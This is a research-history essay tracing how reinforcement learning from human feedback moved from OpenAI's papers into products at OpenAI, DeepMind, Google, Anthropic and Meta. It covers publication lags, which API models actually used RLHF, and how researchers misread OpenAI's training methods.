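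OpenAI opened the GPT-3 API in June 2020. Long Ouyang, the lead author of the InstructGPT paper, has twice explained how the team came to work on instructions. In a talk reported by Andresen (2022) in *OpenAI's InstructGPT*, Ouyang said that RLHF had been a research direction "for a while before GPT-3 was commercialized". He said a colleague suggested finding a friendlier way to interact with the models just before the API launched. Making the original GPT-3 reliable enough for commercial use took a surprising amount of work and was sometimes impossible. The team tried several things, saw early "signs of life" from reinforcement learning and put more effort into it.

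In Arize's *OpenAI on Reinforcement Learning With Human Feedback (RLHF)*, an interview given after ChatGPT came out, Ouyang says the idea came immediately after the launch. His emphasis is also different. He says the alignment team wanted to make models do what people intend, and that improving the models was sometimes a side effect. Ryan Lowe, who came to lead the effort and was interviewed with him, adds that Christiano wrote the document proposing it.

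The two versions differ by weeks at most. Documents show that some of the project's first prompts drew on the API's waiting list, which fits a start around the launch. The difference in motive is harder to settle. Andresen was writing for Scale, which had customers interested in commercial uses, and Ouyang may have chosen his examples accordingly. Both motives could easily have been real. The article appeared twelve days before ChatGPT, so ChatGPT's success cannot have influenced what Ouyang said.

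OpenAI's researchers decided to try the method on a commercial model around the beginning of summer 2020. That September they published the summarisation paper, with most of the training procedure and all of the comparisons. Competitors could therefore read the basic recipe about three months after OpenAI had started turning it into a product, but they could not learn from the paper that OpenAI was doing so, or how well the method handled real customers' requests.

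### How long OpenAI had each method before publishing

The testimony allows an estimate of the publication lag for each of the five projects. Most of these estimates are upper limits, because participants tend to remember when a project began but seldom say when it first worked.

| Project | Published | What limits the lag | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots and Atari games | June 2017 | Christiano started full-time in 2017 | Under six months |
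| Continuing stories, summarising | September 2019 | Nothing groundbreaking by autumn 2018 | Probably under a year |
| Reddit summaries | September 2020 | Follow-up to the 2019 paper | About a year at most |
| Summaries of novels | September 2021 | Begun after the Reddit work, before Christiano left in early 2021 | About a year at most |
| Following instructions | March 2022 | Proposed around June 2020 | Up to 21 months |

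The first figure covers only OpenAI, since Christiano does not say what his co-authors at DeepMind had tried before they worked together. The second depends on what counts as working. If a crude loop that produced dull text counts, Irving's team could have had one early in 2018, and the lag could be as long as 20 months. If the result had to be one that people clearly preferred, a lag of much more than a year is unlikely, based on Ziegler's interview. For the Reddit summaries and the novels, Christiano gives only the order of events. His team may well have started each project before finishing the previous one, which would add a few months.

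For the first four projects, these lags are about as long as it takes to run experiments, check them and write them up. None of the participants describes a finished method that OpenAI decided to keep to itself. They might not volunteer that, and those who spoke were mostly published researchers. A product manager or an executive might remember different decisions. But the parts of their accounts that can be checked, chiefly Christiano's timetable and the state of the language work in 2018, agree well with what was written or said at the time.

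How long OpenAI had InstructGPT before publishing is less certain. The upper limit of 21 months is counted from a proposal, after which the team still had to collect prompts, hire labellers and train the models. The early signs of success that Ouyang describes came at some point in that period, but neither he nor Lowe gives a date. If those signs came in late 2020, OpenAI had a working version well over a year before it published the paper, and already had paying customers who could try it. If they came in late 2021, its researchers wrote up the result almost as soon as they had it.

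## Which OpenAI models were trained on human preferences, and when

The models OpenAI sold provide firmer dates than its researchers' memories. Customers have used its language models since June 2020, but for most of the next two and a half years OpenAI did not tell them how it had trained the newer ones. It eventually listed the methods on a web page, "Model index for researchers", which it later took down. By then other people had copied parts of it. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* and *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (both 2023) repeat the page's descriptions of models they tested. A Chinese article on the developer site CSDN, *GPT3.5, InstructGPT和ChatGPT的关系*, translates the page's main tables.

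The release dates come from other sources. Gilbane (2020), which covers business technology, reported the launch of the API. A footnote to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the blog post that announced InstructGPT, dates the early instruction-following version to January 2021. The date for text-davinci-002 is the month OpenAI announced versions of GPT-3 that could edit and insert text. Weights & Biases' *New Versions of GPT-3 and Codex via the OpenAI API* reprinted that announcement in April 2022.

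| Model | Available from | Training after pretraining | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| davinci | June 2020 | None known | Gilbane; model index |
| davinci-instruct-beta | January 2021 | Supervised fine-tuning on human-written answers | OpenAI; model index |
| text-davinci-001 | By January 2022 | FeedME | OpenAI; model index |
| text-davinci-002 | March 2022 | FeedME | Weights & Biases; model index |
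| text-davinci-003 | Late November 2022 | RLHF, using PPO | Model index |
| ChatGPT | A few days later | RLHF | *GPT3.5, InstructGPT和ChatGPT的关系* |

The first model, davinci, is the original GPT-3. As far as the public knows, OpenAI trained it only to predict the next token, according to *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023). OpenAI introduced ChatGPT as a "sibling model" to InstructGPT. Microsoft Learn's *Is text-davinci-003 GPT 3.0 and different from ChatGPT, GPT-3.5?* says OpenAI built ChatGPT from a model that had finished training in early 2022.

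### What had been in beta for more than a year

On 27 January 2022 OpenAI announced that InstructGPT models were the default on its API, and explained that it used RLHF to make its models safer and more helpful. Two paragraphs later it wrote that the InstructGPT models had been "in beta on the API for more than a year". AIwire (2022), a trade news site, reported the RLHF and beta statements together. A reader who combined them would conclude that customers had been using RLHF models since around early 2021, about 14 months before the InstructGPT paper. If so, this would be the clearest case of OpenAI quietly using the method in a product before publishing it.

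The conclusion is wrong because the model that had been in beta for a year was not trained on people's choices between outputs. OpenAI deployed it in January 2021, and according to Ouyang and colleagues, this early InstructGPT learned only from demonstrations. The model index and *Do large language models and humans have similar behaviors in causal inference* (2023) likewise list supervised fine-tuning on human-written answers as the training method for davinci-instruct-beta.

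In another footnote to its announcement, OpenAI wrote that the models that became the default in January 2022 were updated versions, trained on the same human feedback data with a "similar but slightly different training method". It promised to describe this method in a later publication. According to the index, the method was FeedME, which has no reinforcement learning step.

*Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?* (2021) mentions that at least two instruction-following models appeared on the API in succession while it was being written. The index does not clearly list each of them, which leaves a gap in this record, since an unlisted model could have used a different method. But Ouyang and colleagues refer to the earlier "versions", in the plural, when they say that OpenAI had used only demonstrations, so it is unlikely that any of the models whose users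 supplied the prompts was trained with RLHF.

### From announcement to product

Text-davinci-003 is the first model in the index with a reinforcement learning step. It came out ten months after OpenAI announced InstructGPT and almost nine months after the paper. On this record, OpenAI published the full method before it sold any model that it said it had trained that way.

The index also includes a table that pairs models from OpenAI's papers with their closest equivalents on the API. It pairs davinci-instruct-beta with the supervised version of the largest InstructGPT model, but lists no close match for the RLHF versions, which came in three sizes. The RLHF models, whose results made the InstructGPT paper famous, were apparently never on general sale, at least under any name in the index.

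The paper that competitors read in March 2022 therefore did not describe how OpenAI had trained the product it had been selling for a year. A competitor with a good pretrained model and enough labellers had almost nine months to start selling an RLHF model before OpenAI openly did. OpenAI still had its experienced labellers and supply of customers' prompts.

It is unclear why OpenAI sold the simpler models first. FeedME is easier to run than PPO. After their trouble with the full-sized GPT-3 in 2021, OpenAI's researchers may also have doubted that reinforcement learning was reliable enough for customers. They may instead have found that fine-tuning on the best outputs gave them most of what they wanted at a lower cost.

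Customers seem to have been happy with the simpler models. In January 2022 Jan Leike told Fortune (2022) that OpenAI's human reviewers and beta customers much preferred InstructGPT's responses to those of GPT-3. That spring OpenAI reported in a notice that it had received "overwhelmingly positive feedback" on the instruction-following models. The reviewers may have been judging the RLHF models in the paper, but customers on the API were using models that OpenAI had trained on demonstrations or with FeedME. The customers' approval is therefore much stronger evidence that instruction-following models were worth selling than that the reinforcement learning step was worth the effort.

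The January 2021 deployment also limits the publication lag for the InstructGPT models to about 14 months, whereas participants' memories allowed for up to 21. Ouyang and colleagues ran the reinforcement learning stage on about 31,000 prompts, all from API users of the version OpenAI deployed that January, so they cannot have finished the published models before then. The lag must have been somewhat shorter than 14 months, because collecting and labelling the data also took time. An earlier prototype could have used prompts that labellers wrote, and the "signs of life" that Long Ouyang remembers may have come from one.

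### RLHF at second hand

FeedME models may have benefited from RLHF indirectly, because some of the top-rated outputs they were trained on could have come from RLHF models. Leike described the source as "a mix of previously trained models" and added that probably very few of the samples came from models that had only been pretrained. According to the index entry translated in *GPT3.5, InstructGPT和ChatGPT的关系*, OpenAI trained FeedME models on the best completions from all of its models. OpenAI already had the RLHF models from the InstructGPT paper by March 2022, when text-davinci-002 appeared.

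Ouyang and colleagues write that most of the outputs their labellers compared came from supervised models, but some came from models trained with PPO. According to OpenAI's announcement, the API models used the same human feedback data. Any PPO output in that data rated 7 out of 7 would have qualified for FeedME, so at least a few of the FeedME examples probably came from RLHF models. Neither Leike nor the index gives a proportion.

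If RLHF models generated most of the top-rated samples, text-davinci-002 was something like an inexpensive copy of an RLHF model, and OpenAI's customers would have had part of the benefit of reinforcement learning months before text-davinci-003. If supervised models generated nearly all of them, the main benefit came from labellers rejecting bad answers.

Even the first possibility would not give OpenAI a long commercial head start. The earliest model that the index lists as FeedME is text-davinci-001, and OpenAI's announcement shows that this generation was on the API by 27 January 2022, five weeks before the InstructGPT paper came out. OpenAI could have been selling an earlier FeedME model under a different name in 2021, and customers might then have had some second-hand RLHF for longer, but the index provides no evidence of this.

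### How researchers got text-davinci-002 wrong

Before January 2022, careful researchers recognised that they did not know how OpenAI had trained its instruction-following models. In September 2021, *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?* left these models out of its experiments. The researchers could find only one sentence of documentation, a claim on OpenAI's website that the models were better at following instructions. Without knowing the training data, they could not tell whether a model had already been trained on the tasks in their tests. That November, when tens of thousands of developers were already using the API, OpenAI (2021) opened it to developers without a waiting list. OpenAI listed the instruction-following models among the past year's improvements but again did not explain how it had trained them.

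The InstructGPT announcement and paper seemed to fill this gap. In April 2022, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) called the fine-tuned models on the API InstructGPT and cited Ouyang and colleagues for them. In October, *Analogy Generation by Prompting Large Language Models* (2022) did the same and listed four sizes of InstructGPT, the smallest with 350 million parameters. Ouyang and colleagues had trained only three sizes, the smallest with 1.3 billion, so at least one of the models on sale was not from their paper. In December, *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers* (2022) also treated text-davinci-002 as the InstructGPT from that paper, and relied on an outside estimate for its size.

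These researchers were not wrong to use the name InstructGPT, since OpenAI calls text-davinci-002 "an InstructGPT model" in the passage of its index that Microsoft Learn quotes. The mistake was to think that the name identified a training method. Ouyang and colleagues had encouraged this mistake by writing that they call the resulting models InstructGPT at the end of their description of PPO.

The index also revealed that OpenAI had built text-davinci-002 on code-davinci-002, a newer model than the original GPT-3, which was the base for text-davinci-001. The training data for code-davinci-002 included billions of lines of source code. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* describes how these models are related. OpenAI had not publicly used the name GPT-3.5 before the index appeared, so outsiders generally took text-davinci-002 for a version of GPT-3. Anyone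 who compared it with davinci to measure the effect of human feedback was also measuring the effect of a different pretrained model.

The model's behaviour misled people too. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* describes how text-davinci-002's unusual certainty about particular answers was mistaken for a sign of RLHF. The inference was reasonable. Pretraining rewards a model for giving each possible next token a realistic probability, so it should spread probability widely when many continuations are plausible. Reinforcement learning rewards it for finding an answer that scores well, which can make its outputs much less varied. But text-davinci-002 was trained with FeedME, a form of supervised fine-tuning. Either supervised fine-tuning can also cause this certainty, or the model had copied it from RLHF models whose outputs were in its training data. Nobody outside OpenAI could tell which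 explanation was right by using the API.

The correction came in November 2022. Several unnamed sources, whom the post calls credible, had told the writer that text-davinci-002 was not an RLHF model. The writer found OpenAI's footnote about a "slightly different" method only after hearing this. A commenter linked to the index when it became available.

Some researchers quickly updated their descriptions of OpenAI's models. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023), the follow-up to the April 2022 paper, calls text-davinci-001 a FeedME model. In June 2023, *Exploring the Robustness of Large Language Models for Solving Programming Problems* still described both text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 as based on RLHF, which was true only of text-davinci-003. Possible differences in training data complicate the question of how much better text-davinci-003 was than text-davinci-002.

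### Did OpenAI mislead people?

The argument resumed on LessWrong in February 2025, when a user accused OpenAI of lying about its research. A commenter linked to *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, where the forum had already discussed the facts. The accuser had thought OpenAI deceitful about other things, such as its conversion to a for-profit company, but had trusted its statements about research.

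Another participant disagreed that OpenAI had lied, saying that it never explicitly called text-davinci-002 the model in the InstructGPT paper, though readers could easily get that impression if they didn't read the documentation very carefully. The participant conceded that the company had done little to clear up the confusion, and credited individual researchers with doing so. The accuser responded by asking for a single person who had read the documentation correctly between January and October 2022. The accuser now claimed that OpenAI had lied, or had at least been extremely misleading, during those ten months, but was less sure about the period after the index.

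The index may have been published later than October. The writer of the correction did not know of it in November, and the commenter who linked to it described it as newly released. By then it already listed text-davinci-003, which was released at the end of November. OpenAI could have published a first version in October and added to it later. If the first version came out after October, the confusion lasted a little longer than the accuser claimed.

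The main text of OpenAI's announcement supports the weaker charge, because someone who skipped the footnotes would have come away with a false belief about what customers were using. The text introduces RLHF as the way OpenAI improved its models, reports the results, and says that "these InstructGPT models" are now the default. It also cites OpenAI's earlier RLHF papers and presents the release as the first time the company had applied its alignment research to its product.

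The announcement was misleading, but there is little evidence that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone. The footnote was accurate, if vague, and a company determined to hide the difference could have left it out. The word "similar" is also easier to defend if many of the top-rated samples came from RLHF models. Some researchers count training a model on its own highest-rated outputs as a simple kind of reinforcement learning, although others find that use of the term confusing.

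Competitors who didn't know someone at OpenAI had only the same public material. They could read how to train an RLHF model and pay to use a model that followed instructions well, but until the index appeared they had no reliable way to tell whether the published method had produced that model. A company that assumed it had would have credited reinforcement learning with the success of text-davinci-002, and might have invested in PPO when training on a good set of filtered answers would have achieved much of the same improvement. The writer who publicly corrected the mistake in November 2022 had studied the model for months before learning of it from private sources.

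## What DeepMind, Google and Anthropic had before and after the papers

OpenAI's nearest rivals had less to learn from its papers on RLHF than anyone else. DeepMind researchers had co-written the first one, Google had the same parent company as DeepMind, and some of Anthropic's founders had worked on RLHF at OpenAI. The three companies' records show how long a company that already knew about RLHF took to use it.

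### DeepMind and games

The 2017 paper had three DeepMind authors: Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg. Legg had co-founded the company, so its leaders almost certainly knew about the work.

The two laboratories kept working together. In November 2018, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, whose authors included Leike and Legg from DeepMind and Dario Amodei and Geoffrey Irving from OpenAI, added recordings of people playing to the human preferences used in training. Adding these demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play. The agent first learned to imitate the recordings, then the researchers trained a reward model on both preferences and demonstrations and used reinforcement learning to improve the agent further, the same order OpenAI later followed in training InstructGPT.

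The same month, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) turned the approach into a research programme. It discussed what might go wrong when researchers extended the approach to complex and general tasks, and suggested remedies. DeepMind therefore had the idea, a prototype and a public plan by the end of 2018. OpenAI published its first results on language ten months after that paper, and DeepMind published its own in March 2022.

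### GopherCite and Sparrow

DeepMind's first language system of this kind, GopherCite, answers factual questions and backs each answer with a quotation from a web page. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues built it from Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter language model, and described it in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022). The system sends the user's question to Google Search and gives the model long passages from the results. The model then writes an answer and a supporting quotation, with its output restricted so that the quotation matches the source word for word.

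Menick and colleagues needed examples of such answers, but no good enough collection existed. They prompted Gopher with a few samples to produce tens of thousands of candidates and asked contractors which were good, instead of paying people to write answers. They kept about 5,000. The researchers fine-tuned Gopher on these for only 60 steps, trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on 33,242 rated pairs, and then ran reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. They ran this loop four times for short answers and twice more for longer ones. Only contractors who agreed with the researchers on at least 85% of a set of test items supplied training data.

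Human raters found the best versions' answers both plausible and supported by the quotation for 80% of short factual questions and 67% of questions that asked for an explanation. The samples were small, at 115 and 121 questions. The 80% figure comes from the supervised model, which was not trained with reinforcement learning. It wrote 64 answers to each question, and the reward model picked one. The 67% figure comes from the reinforcement learning version, and the reward model again chose among its answers.

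Sparrow, a chatbot that can search the web, followed six months later. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*. They started from Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, and wrote 23 rules for it, such as not making threats and not offering financial advice. In one task, raters chose the best of several replies. In another, a rater tried to make the chatbot break a particular rule and then reported whether it had. The judgements from each task trained a separate reward model, and reinforcement learning maximised the sum of the two scores, along with some automatic checks on form and length. During this training the chatbot also wrote the user's side of the conversation, which gave it new situations to practise on.

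When Sparrow cited evidence, raters judged its answer plausible and supported 78% of the time. When people tried to make it break a particular rule, it did so in 8% of conversations. The training helped with some rules, but it did not reduce stereotypes, insults, microaggressions, or medical and legal advice. Glaese and colleagues suggest that this was partly because they had collected less data on those rules, to protect their raters from upsetting material.

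Both DeepMind projects differed from OpenAI's system in using advantage actor-critic (A2C), an older and simpler algorithm than PPO. For Sparrow, the researchers also had to hold five models of Chinchilla's size in memory at once, so they had the models share most of their layers and trained only the last 16 layers of each. A laboratory with DeepMind's experience of reinforcement learning could evidently work out this kind of engineering itself.

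In the GopherCite paper, Menick and colleagues write that their approach follows the papers of 2017, 2019 and 2020. Irving co-authored both the 2019 paper and GopherCite, so DeepMind could have learned most of the 2019 paper's contents by asking him. The citation therefore doesn't necessarily mean that they learned the method by reading.

### Why DeepMind came to language later

DeepMind's first RLHF paper on language, Menick and colleagues' GopherCite, came 30 months after OpenAI's. The simplest explanation is that DeepMind lacked a suitable model. Menick and colleagues say that generating training examples from a prompt had only recently become practical, because it takes a capable language model, and they cite GPT-3 and Gopher. DeepMind publicly described Gopher in 2021 and published GopherCite soon afterwards.

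This explains GopherCite's design better than it explains the whole delay. OpenAI ran its 2019 experiments on GPT-2, which it released publicly the same year. DeepMind could have run similar experiments on that model without waiting for one of its own.

A lack of know-how also does little to explain DeepMind's delay, at least after Irving arrived around October 2019, because he had started OpenAI's language team and knew what had gone wrong in the 2019 experiments. DeepMind still took another 29 months to publish. Its researchers may have preferred games and simulated worlds, where the company had made its name, and Irving may have needed colleagues and computing power that were going to other projects. Nobody involved explains the delay in these papers.

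DeepMind may also have had a language prototype for some time before March 2022. Menick and colleagues mention that OpenAI released WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that searches the web and cites sources, while they were developing GopherCite. WebGPT came out in 2021, so GopherCite was under way before the end of that year. GopherCite's six rounds of collecting ratings and retraining also suggest many months of work. The paper does not give a starting date, but a publication lag of six months to a year would fit.

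### Google's LaMDA

Google published *LaMDA*, the paper describing its conversational model, in January 2022, after four of OpenAI's five papers were out. The model's developers used human ratings extensively but did not use RLHF.

According to *Deanthropomorphising NLP* (2022), people labelled LaMDA's outputs for whether they were sensible, specific and interesting, whether they broke a safety policy, and how well outside sources supported them. Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic compared LaMDA with their own system in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They say that Google used a mix of supervised techniques, some for writing replies and some for judging them. LaMDA generated many candidate replies, and a model trained on the ratings picked one. Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind, who also compared LaMDA with their own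 system, likewise describe its training as supervised learning and ranking, without reinforcement learning.

This is preference-based fine-tuning, and Google had already done most of the work of building a reward model. Google's choice to ask for absolute scores rather than comparisons is harder to understand, because Ziegler and colleagues had reported in 2019 that people struggled to give absolute scores consistently.

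Publishing the method did not guarantee that competitors would use it. Google built LaMDA without reinforcement learning from human feedback, although its researchers could read all of OpenAI's papers up to the end of 2021 and could have asked colleagues at DeepMind, three of whom had helped to write the first paper. Google's researchers may have judged that picking the best of many replies was good enough, or the team may not have included anyone who wanted to try reinforcement learning.

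Google adopted RLHF for its chatbot within about a year and a half of LaMDA. In 2023 Casper and colleagues listed Bard, the chatbot Google released that year, among the models fine-tuned with RLHF. They were surveying the field from outside, so their list shows that Google had used the method in a product by then, but not when it started. The InstructGPT paper, Sparrow and ChatGPT all appeared between LaMDA and that list. If Google's chatbot developers began using RLHF before December 2022, they probably got it from the papers or from their colleagues at DeepMind. If they began afterwards, they may have been reacting to ChatGPT's success.

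### Anthropic's first papers

Anthropic began in 2021. According to its *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the founding team had led the effort to train GPT-3. Two of the founders, Amodei and Tom Brown, had also co-written both the 2017 paper on robots and games and the 2019 paper on language.

In December 2021, Anthropic published its first work on an assistant, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021). The researchers began with the simplest method they could think of, which was to give models of up to 52 billion parameters a 4,600-word prompt containing 14 invented conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. They then used "context distillation", which trains a model to behave the same way without the prompt as with it.

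Most of the rest of the paper is about reward models, which Anthropic calls preference models. Askell and colleagues compared training a model to imitate good answers with training it to rank better answers above worse ones. Ranking did much better on tasks where quality varies by degree, such as summarising, but made little difference where an answer is simply right or wrong, such as writing a program that must pass tests. They also found that a reward model needed fewer human comparisons if it was first trained on public data that contained people's preferences, such as the popularity of answers on the website Stack Exchange.

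All of this was preparation for RLHF. Askell and colleagues wrote that they studied reward models partly to learn what to expect from reinforcement learning, since a model that cannot distinguish good answers from bad ones will have difficulty learning to produce good ones. They had also built an interface that showed people two replies and recorded which one they chose. In December 2021, Anthropic had the idea of RLHF, the reward models and a way to collect comparisons, but the techniques it reported using on the assistant itself were prompting and context distillation.

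One of the test sets in the paper was OpenAI's collection of summary comparisons from 2020. Amodei and Brown could take their knowledge with them when they left OpenAI, but not its data, so publication was useful even to a company that already had the know-how. However, Anthropic used these comparisons mainly to measure its reward models rather than to train its assistant.

### RLHF at Anthropic

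Four months later Bai and colleagues described the full method. Crowdworkers talked to a model about anything they liked and chose between two replies at every turn. They chose the better reply when the goal was helpfulness, but when it was harmlessness they tried to provoke the model and chose the more harmful reply.

| Model that wrote the replies | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
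|---|---|---|
| Context-distilled model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| The same model, with a reward model picking the best of several replies (usually 16) | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Models trained with RLHF, updated about once a week | 22,000 | None |

These add up to about 162,000 comparisons, two and a half times as many as OpenAI had used for its Reddit summaries. Anthropic supervised its labellers far less closely than OpenAI had. Bai and colleagues checked how well people wrote but did not screen them for agreement with the researchers, hoping that the variety and number of labellers would make up for the lack of careful filtering. Researchers and crowdworkers agreed on only about 63% of comparisons, against 77% in OpenAI's 2020 project. The models still improved, perhaps because the skill in managing labellers that OpenAI's team had worked hard to learn mattered less for a chatbot than for summaries,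 or because the larger collection compensated for its absence.

Crowdworkers preferred the final model's replies to those of hired professional writers about 57% of the time, although Bai and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from this. On standard tests without worked examples in the prompt, the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better after RLHF, while small models did worse. Models trained only to be helpful were much easier to provoke into harmful replies, and training on both helpfulness and harmlessness data reduced the problem.

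Anthropic's system differed from InstructGPT in several ways. It had no supervised fine-tuning on written answers, and its largest reward model had 52 billion parameters, compared with 6 billion for OpenAI's. Anthropic also retrained its models every week on new conversations.

Anthropic's RLHF project was well advanced when OpenAI posted the InstructGPT paper on 4 March 2022. Anthropic's own paper followed on 12 April. Its last batch of comparisons took about five weeks to collect and came from models that had already gone through RLHF, so Anthropic must have had such models by early March at the latest. Before that, it had gathered some 140,000 comparisons using simpler models. Anthropic was about 15 months old when it published, so the publication lag cannot have been longer than that, and the December paper suggests it was much shorter.

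### The Claude that came before ChatGPT

Anthropic says it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and decided to use it for safety research rather than release it. It gives this as an example of its caution about demonstrating the most advanced AI capabilities, and says it began to deploy Claude once the gap between the model and the best public systems had narrowed. It published this account on 8 March 2023, six days before Claude's launch. The first version is also sometimes dated to August 2022, which may refer to a later stage of training but is still before ChatGPT's release.

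Amodei has since given a more dramatic reason for the delay. NDTV reported in 2026 that he said on a podcast the company had feared starting an arms race that would leave too little time to build such systems safely. He thought the delay had probably gained the world a few months and lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI. The two explanations are compatible, but both make the company look good, and outsiders can't easily tell how ready the model was for customers. He also said a couple of other companies could see how powerful the models were. If so, a few laboratories knew what an assistant like this could do before the public did.

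Anthropic did not say in its statement how it trained the first Claude. It probably used RLHF, since it was publishing work on RLHF assistants that same spring, but neither document identifies Claude as one of the models in the April paper. Anthropic was still using RLHF at the end of the year. *Constitutional AI* (2022) replaces human judgements about harm with an AI model's judgements, but it starts from helpful models trained with RLHF.

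Anthropic published its RLHF method in April 2022, more than seven months before ChatGPT, but held back its chatbot. Bai and colleagues described their procedure, released their helpfulness comparison data and advised others on using RLHF. They also wrote that models trained this way are likely to be more user-friendly and easier to deploy. Anthropic says it generally does not publish research that makes AI more capable, but it puts RLHF in a separate category of work, aimed at making models helpful, honest and harmless, even though such work can be economically valuable. Publishing the method while withholding the chatbot makes some sense, because a public chatbot attracts the attention of executives and investors in a way that a technical paper does not. However, a competitor's engineers would have learned more from the paper and the data than from talking to Claude.

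Anthropic did not release Claude to customers until 14 March 2023, according to the programmer Simon Willison's log of model releases (Willison, 2026). It offered Claude and a second version, Claude Instant, through a web page and a service for programmers.

### Who moved where

By 2022, each of the three laboratories that had published RLHF work on large language models employed someone who had helped write one of the first papers.

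| Person | Earlier work on the method | Move |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Irving | Started OpenAI's language team; 2019 paper | OpenAI to DeepMind, around October 2019 |
| Dario Amodei and Tom Brown | 2017 and 2019 papers | OpenAI to Anthropic, which they co-founded in 2021 |
| Jan Leike | 2017 paper and 2018 research programme | DeepMind to OpenAI, between November 2018 and January 2022; OpenAI to Anthropic, May 2024 |

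Researchers who knew the method moved to OpenAI as well as away from it. Leike worked on it at DeepMind before becoming a leader of the team behind InstructGPT. Contrary Research, which profiles private companies, lists him among Anthropic's senior hires of May 2024.

People at different companies also kept talking to each other. Askell and colleagues thank Leike and Jeff Wu, the lead author of OpenAI's work on summarising novels, for comments on a draft, and Christiano for discussions. So Anthropic was getting advice from people who had written OpenAI's papers, as well as reading the papers.

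### Was any of them an independent case?

Christiano doubts that RLHF would have gone unused without his team's work. Shortly after ChatGPT came out, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disputed this in an exchange with him. Habryka argued that in the long gap between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, no other laboratory focused on making AI more capable had set up RLHF, except Anthropic. He didn't count Anthropic because much of its staff had come from OpenAI, and said he would have been more impressed by teams at organisations that did not owe their interest in RLHF to Christiano. Habryka put the gap at a year and a half, but it was nearly two and a half years, which strengthens his argument.

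He is right that Anthropic's use of RLHF cannot show that outsiders would have come up with the method or thought it worth the trouble, because two of Anthropic's founders had worked on the method from the start. But Anthropic does show that people who understood the method could start a new company and, without OpenAI's software, labellers or customers, have it running on a model of 52 billion parameters in little more than a year.

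Habryka's claim overlooks DeepMind, which released both GopherCite and Sparrow before ChatGPT came out. DeepMind was interested in capable AI, and its staff had not come over from OpenAI as a group. Of GopherCite's eleven authors and Sparrow's 34, only Irving had worked on OpenAI's RLHF papers. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, is among Sparrow's authors, so the project had support well beyond one recruit.

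DeepMind nevertheless fails the stricter test of being an outsider that discovered or adopted RLHF unprompted, because it was one of the places where the method began. Christiano was the lead author of the joint 2017 paper, and Irving had worked alongside him at OpenAI. Without either of them, DeepMind might have applied the method to language later or not at all. Leike, Martic and Legg might equally have done so without help, since they had published a plan for extending the method in 2018. DeepMind's example does show that a second large laboratory, with its own managers and algorithms, could take an interest in RLHF before anyone had made money from it.

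That leaves Google's LaMDA team as the nearest thing to an independent case, and it chose to pick among rated replies instead of using reinforcement learning. Habryka could take this as support, since a rich company with strong reasons to build a good chatbot passed over reinforcement learning. But Christiano has said that without RLHF, cruder alternatives would most likely work just as well, and LaMDA's method is one of these. Which reading is right depends on how well such alternatives perform, and we can't tell that from LaMDA's design alone.

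### What each laboratory had, and when

| Laboratory | Prototype | Routine use on large language models | Public product |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | Games by June 2017; language by March 2022 | Two large models by September 2022 | None described in its papers |
| Google | LaMDA did not use RLHF in January 2022 | Between LaMDA and Bard's listing in 2023 | By 2023, with Bard |
| Anthropic | Language by early March 2022 | Weekly retraining by spring 2022 | March 2023 |

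OpenAI published a prototype of RLHF for language models in September 2019, about two and a half years before DeepMind and Anthropic published theirs. Its lead in routine use was much smaller. In September 2021 its researchers still had problems they couldn't explain with RLHF on the full-sized GPT-3, and in spring 2022 Anthropic was retraining a 52-billion-parameter model every week. OpenAI did not openly sell a model trained with RLHF until November 2022, after Anthropic had trained its first Claude.

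DeepMind's place in the table is the least certain. Two research systems in six months, built on different models, suggest that RLHF was becoming routine there. But Glaese and colleagues write that Sparrow's rules would need much more work before real use, and neither paper shows that other teams at DeepMind were training their models this way. The papers also don't document DeepMind's work between November 2018 and GopherCite. If Irving's colleagues at DeepMind tried RLHF on a small language model in 2020, as his former colleagues at OpenAI had in 2019, DeepMind was closer to OpenAI than its publications suggest.

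## When other developers adopted the method and where they learned it

DeepMind, Google and Anthropic could all ask someone who had worked on the first RLHF papers. Most other developers had no one like that to ask, so the timing of their work depended more on what they could learn from public sources.

If these developers learned how to do RLHF from the papers, it should appear in their systems fairly soon after one of the papers was published, allowing some months to collect comparisons and train a model. If the papers only confirmed what they were already doing, their own programmes should have begun earlier. If they knew about the method but doubted that it was worth the money, most should have adopted it soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022.

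More than one of these can be true of the same company, which might get its reason for using a method from one source and its instructions from another. The InstructGPT paper also came out less than nine months before ChatGPT, so a company that read the paper and spent a year building its own version would appear to be reacting to ChatGPT. Meta is the most useful case because it published detailed accounts of one chatbot from before ChatGPT and another from after it.

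### Meta in 2022: feedback without reinforcement learning

*BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, August 2022) described a chatbot that Meta had put on a public website. Meta built the largest version from OPT-175B, an openly released model with as many parameters as the largest GPT-3. Users could give each reply a thumbs up or down, choose a reason for disliking it and explain what the chatbot should have done. So five months after the InstructGPT paper, Meta had a very large language model, a chatbot and a way to collect human judgements of its replies.

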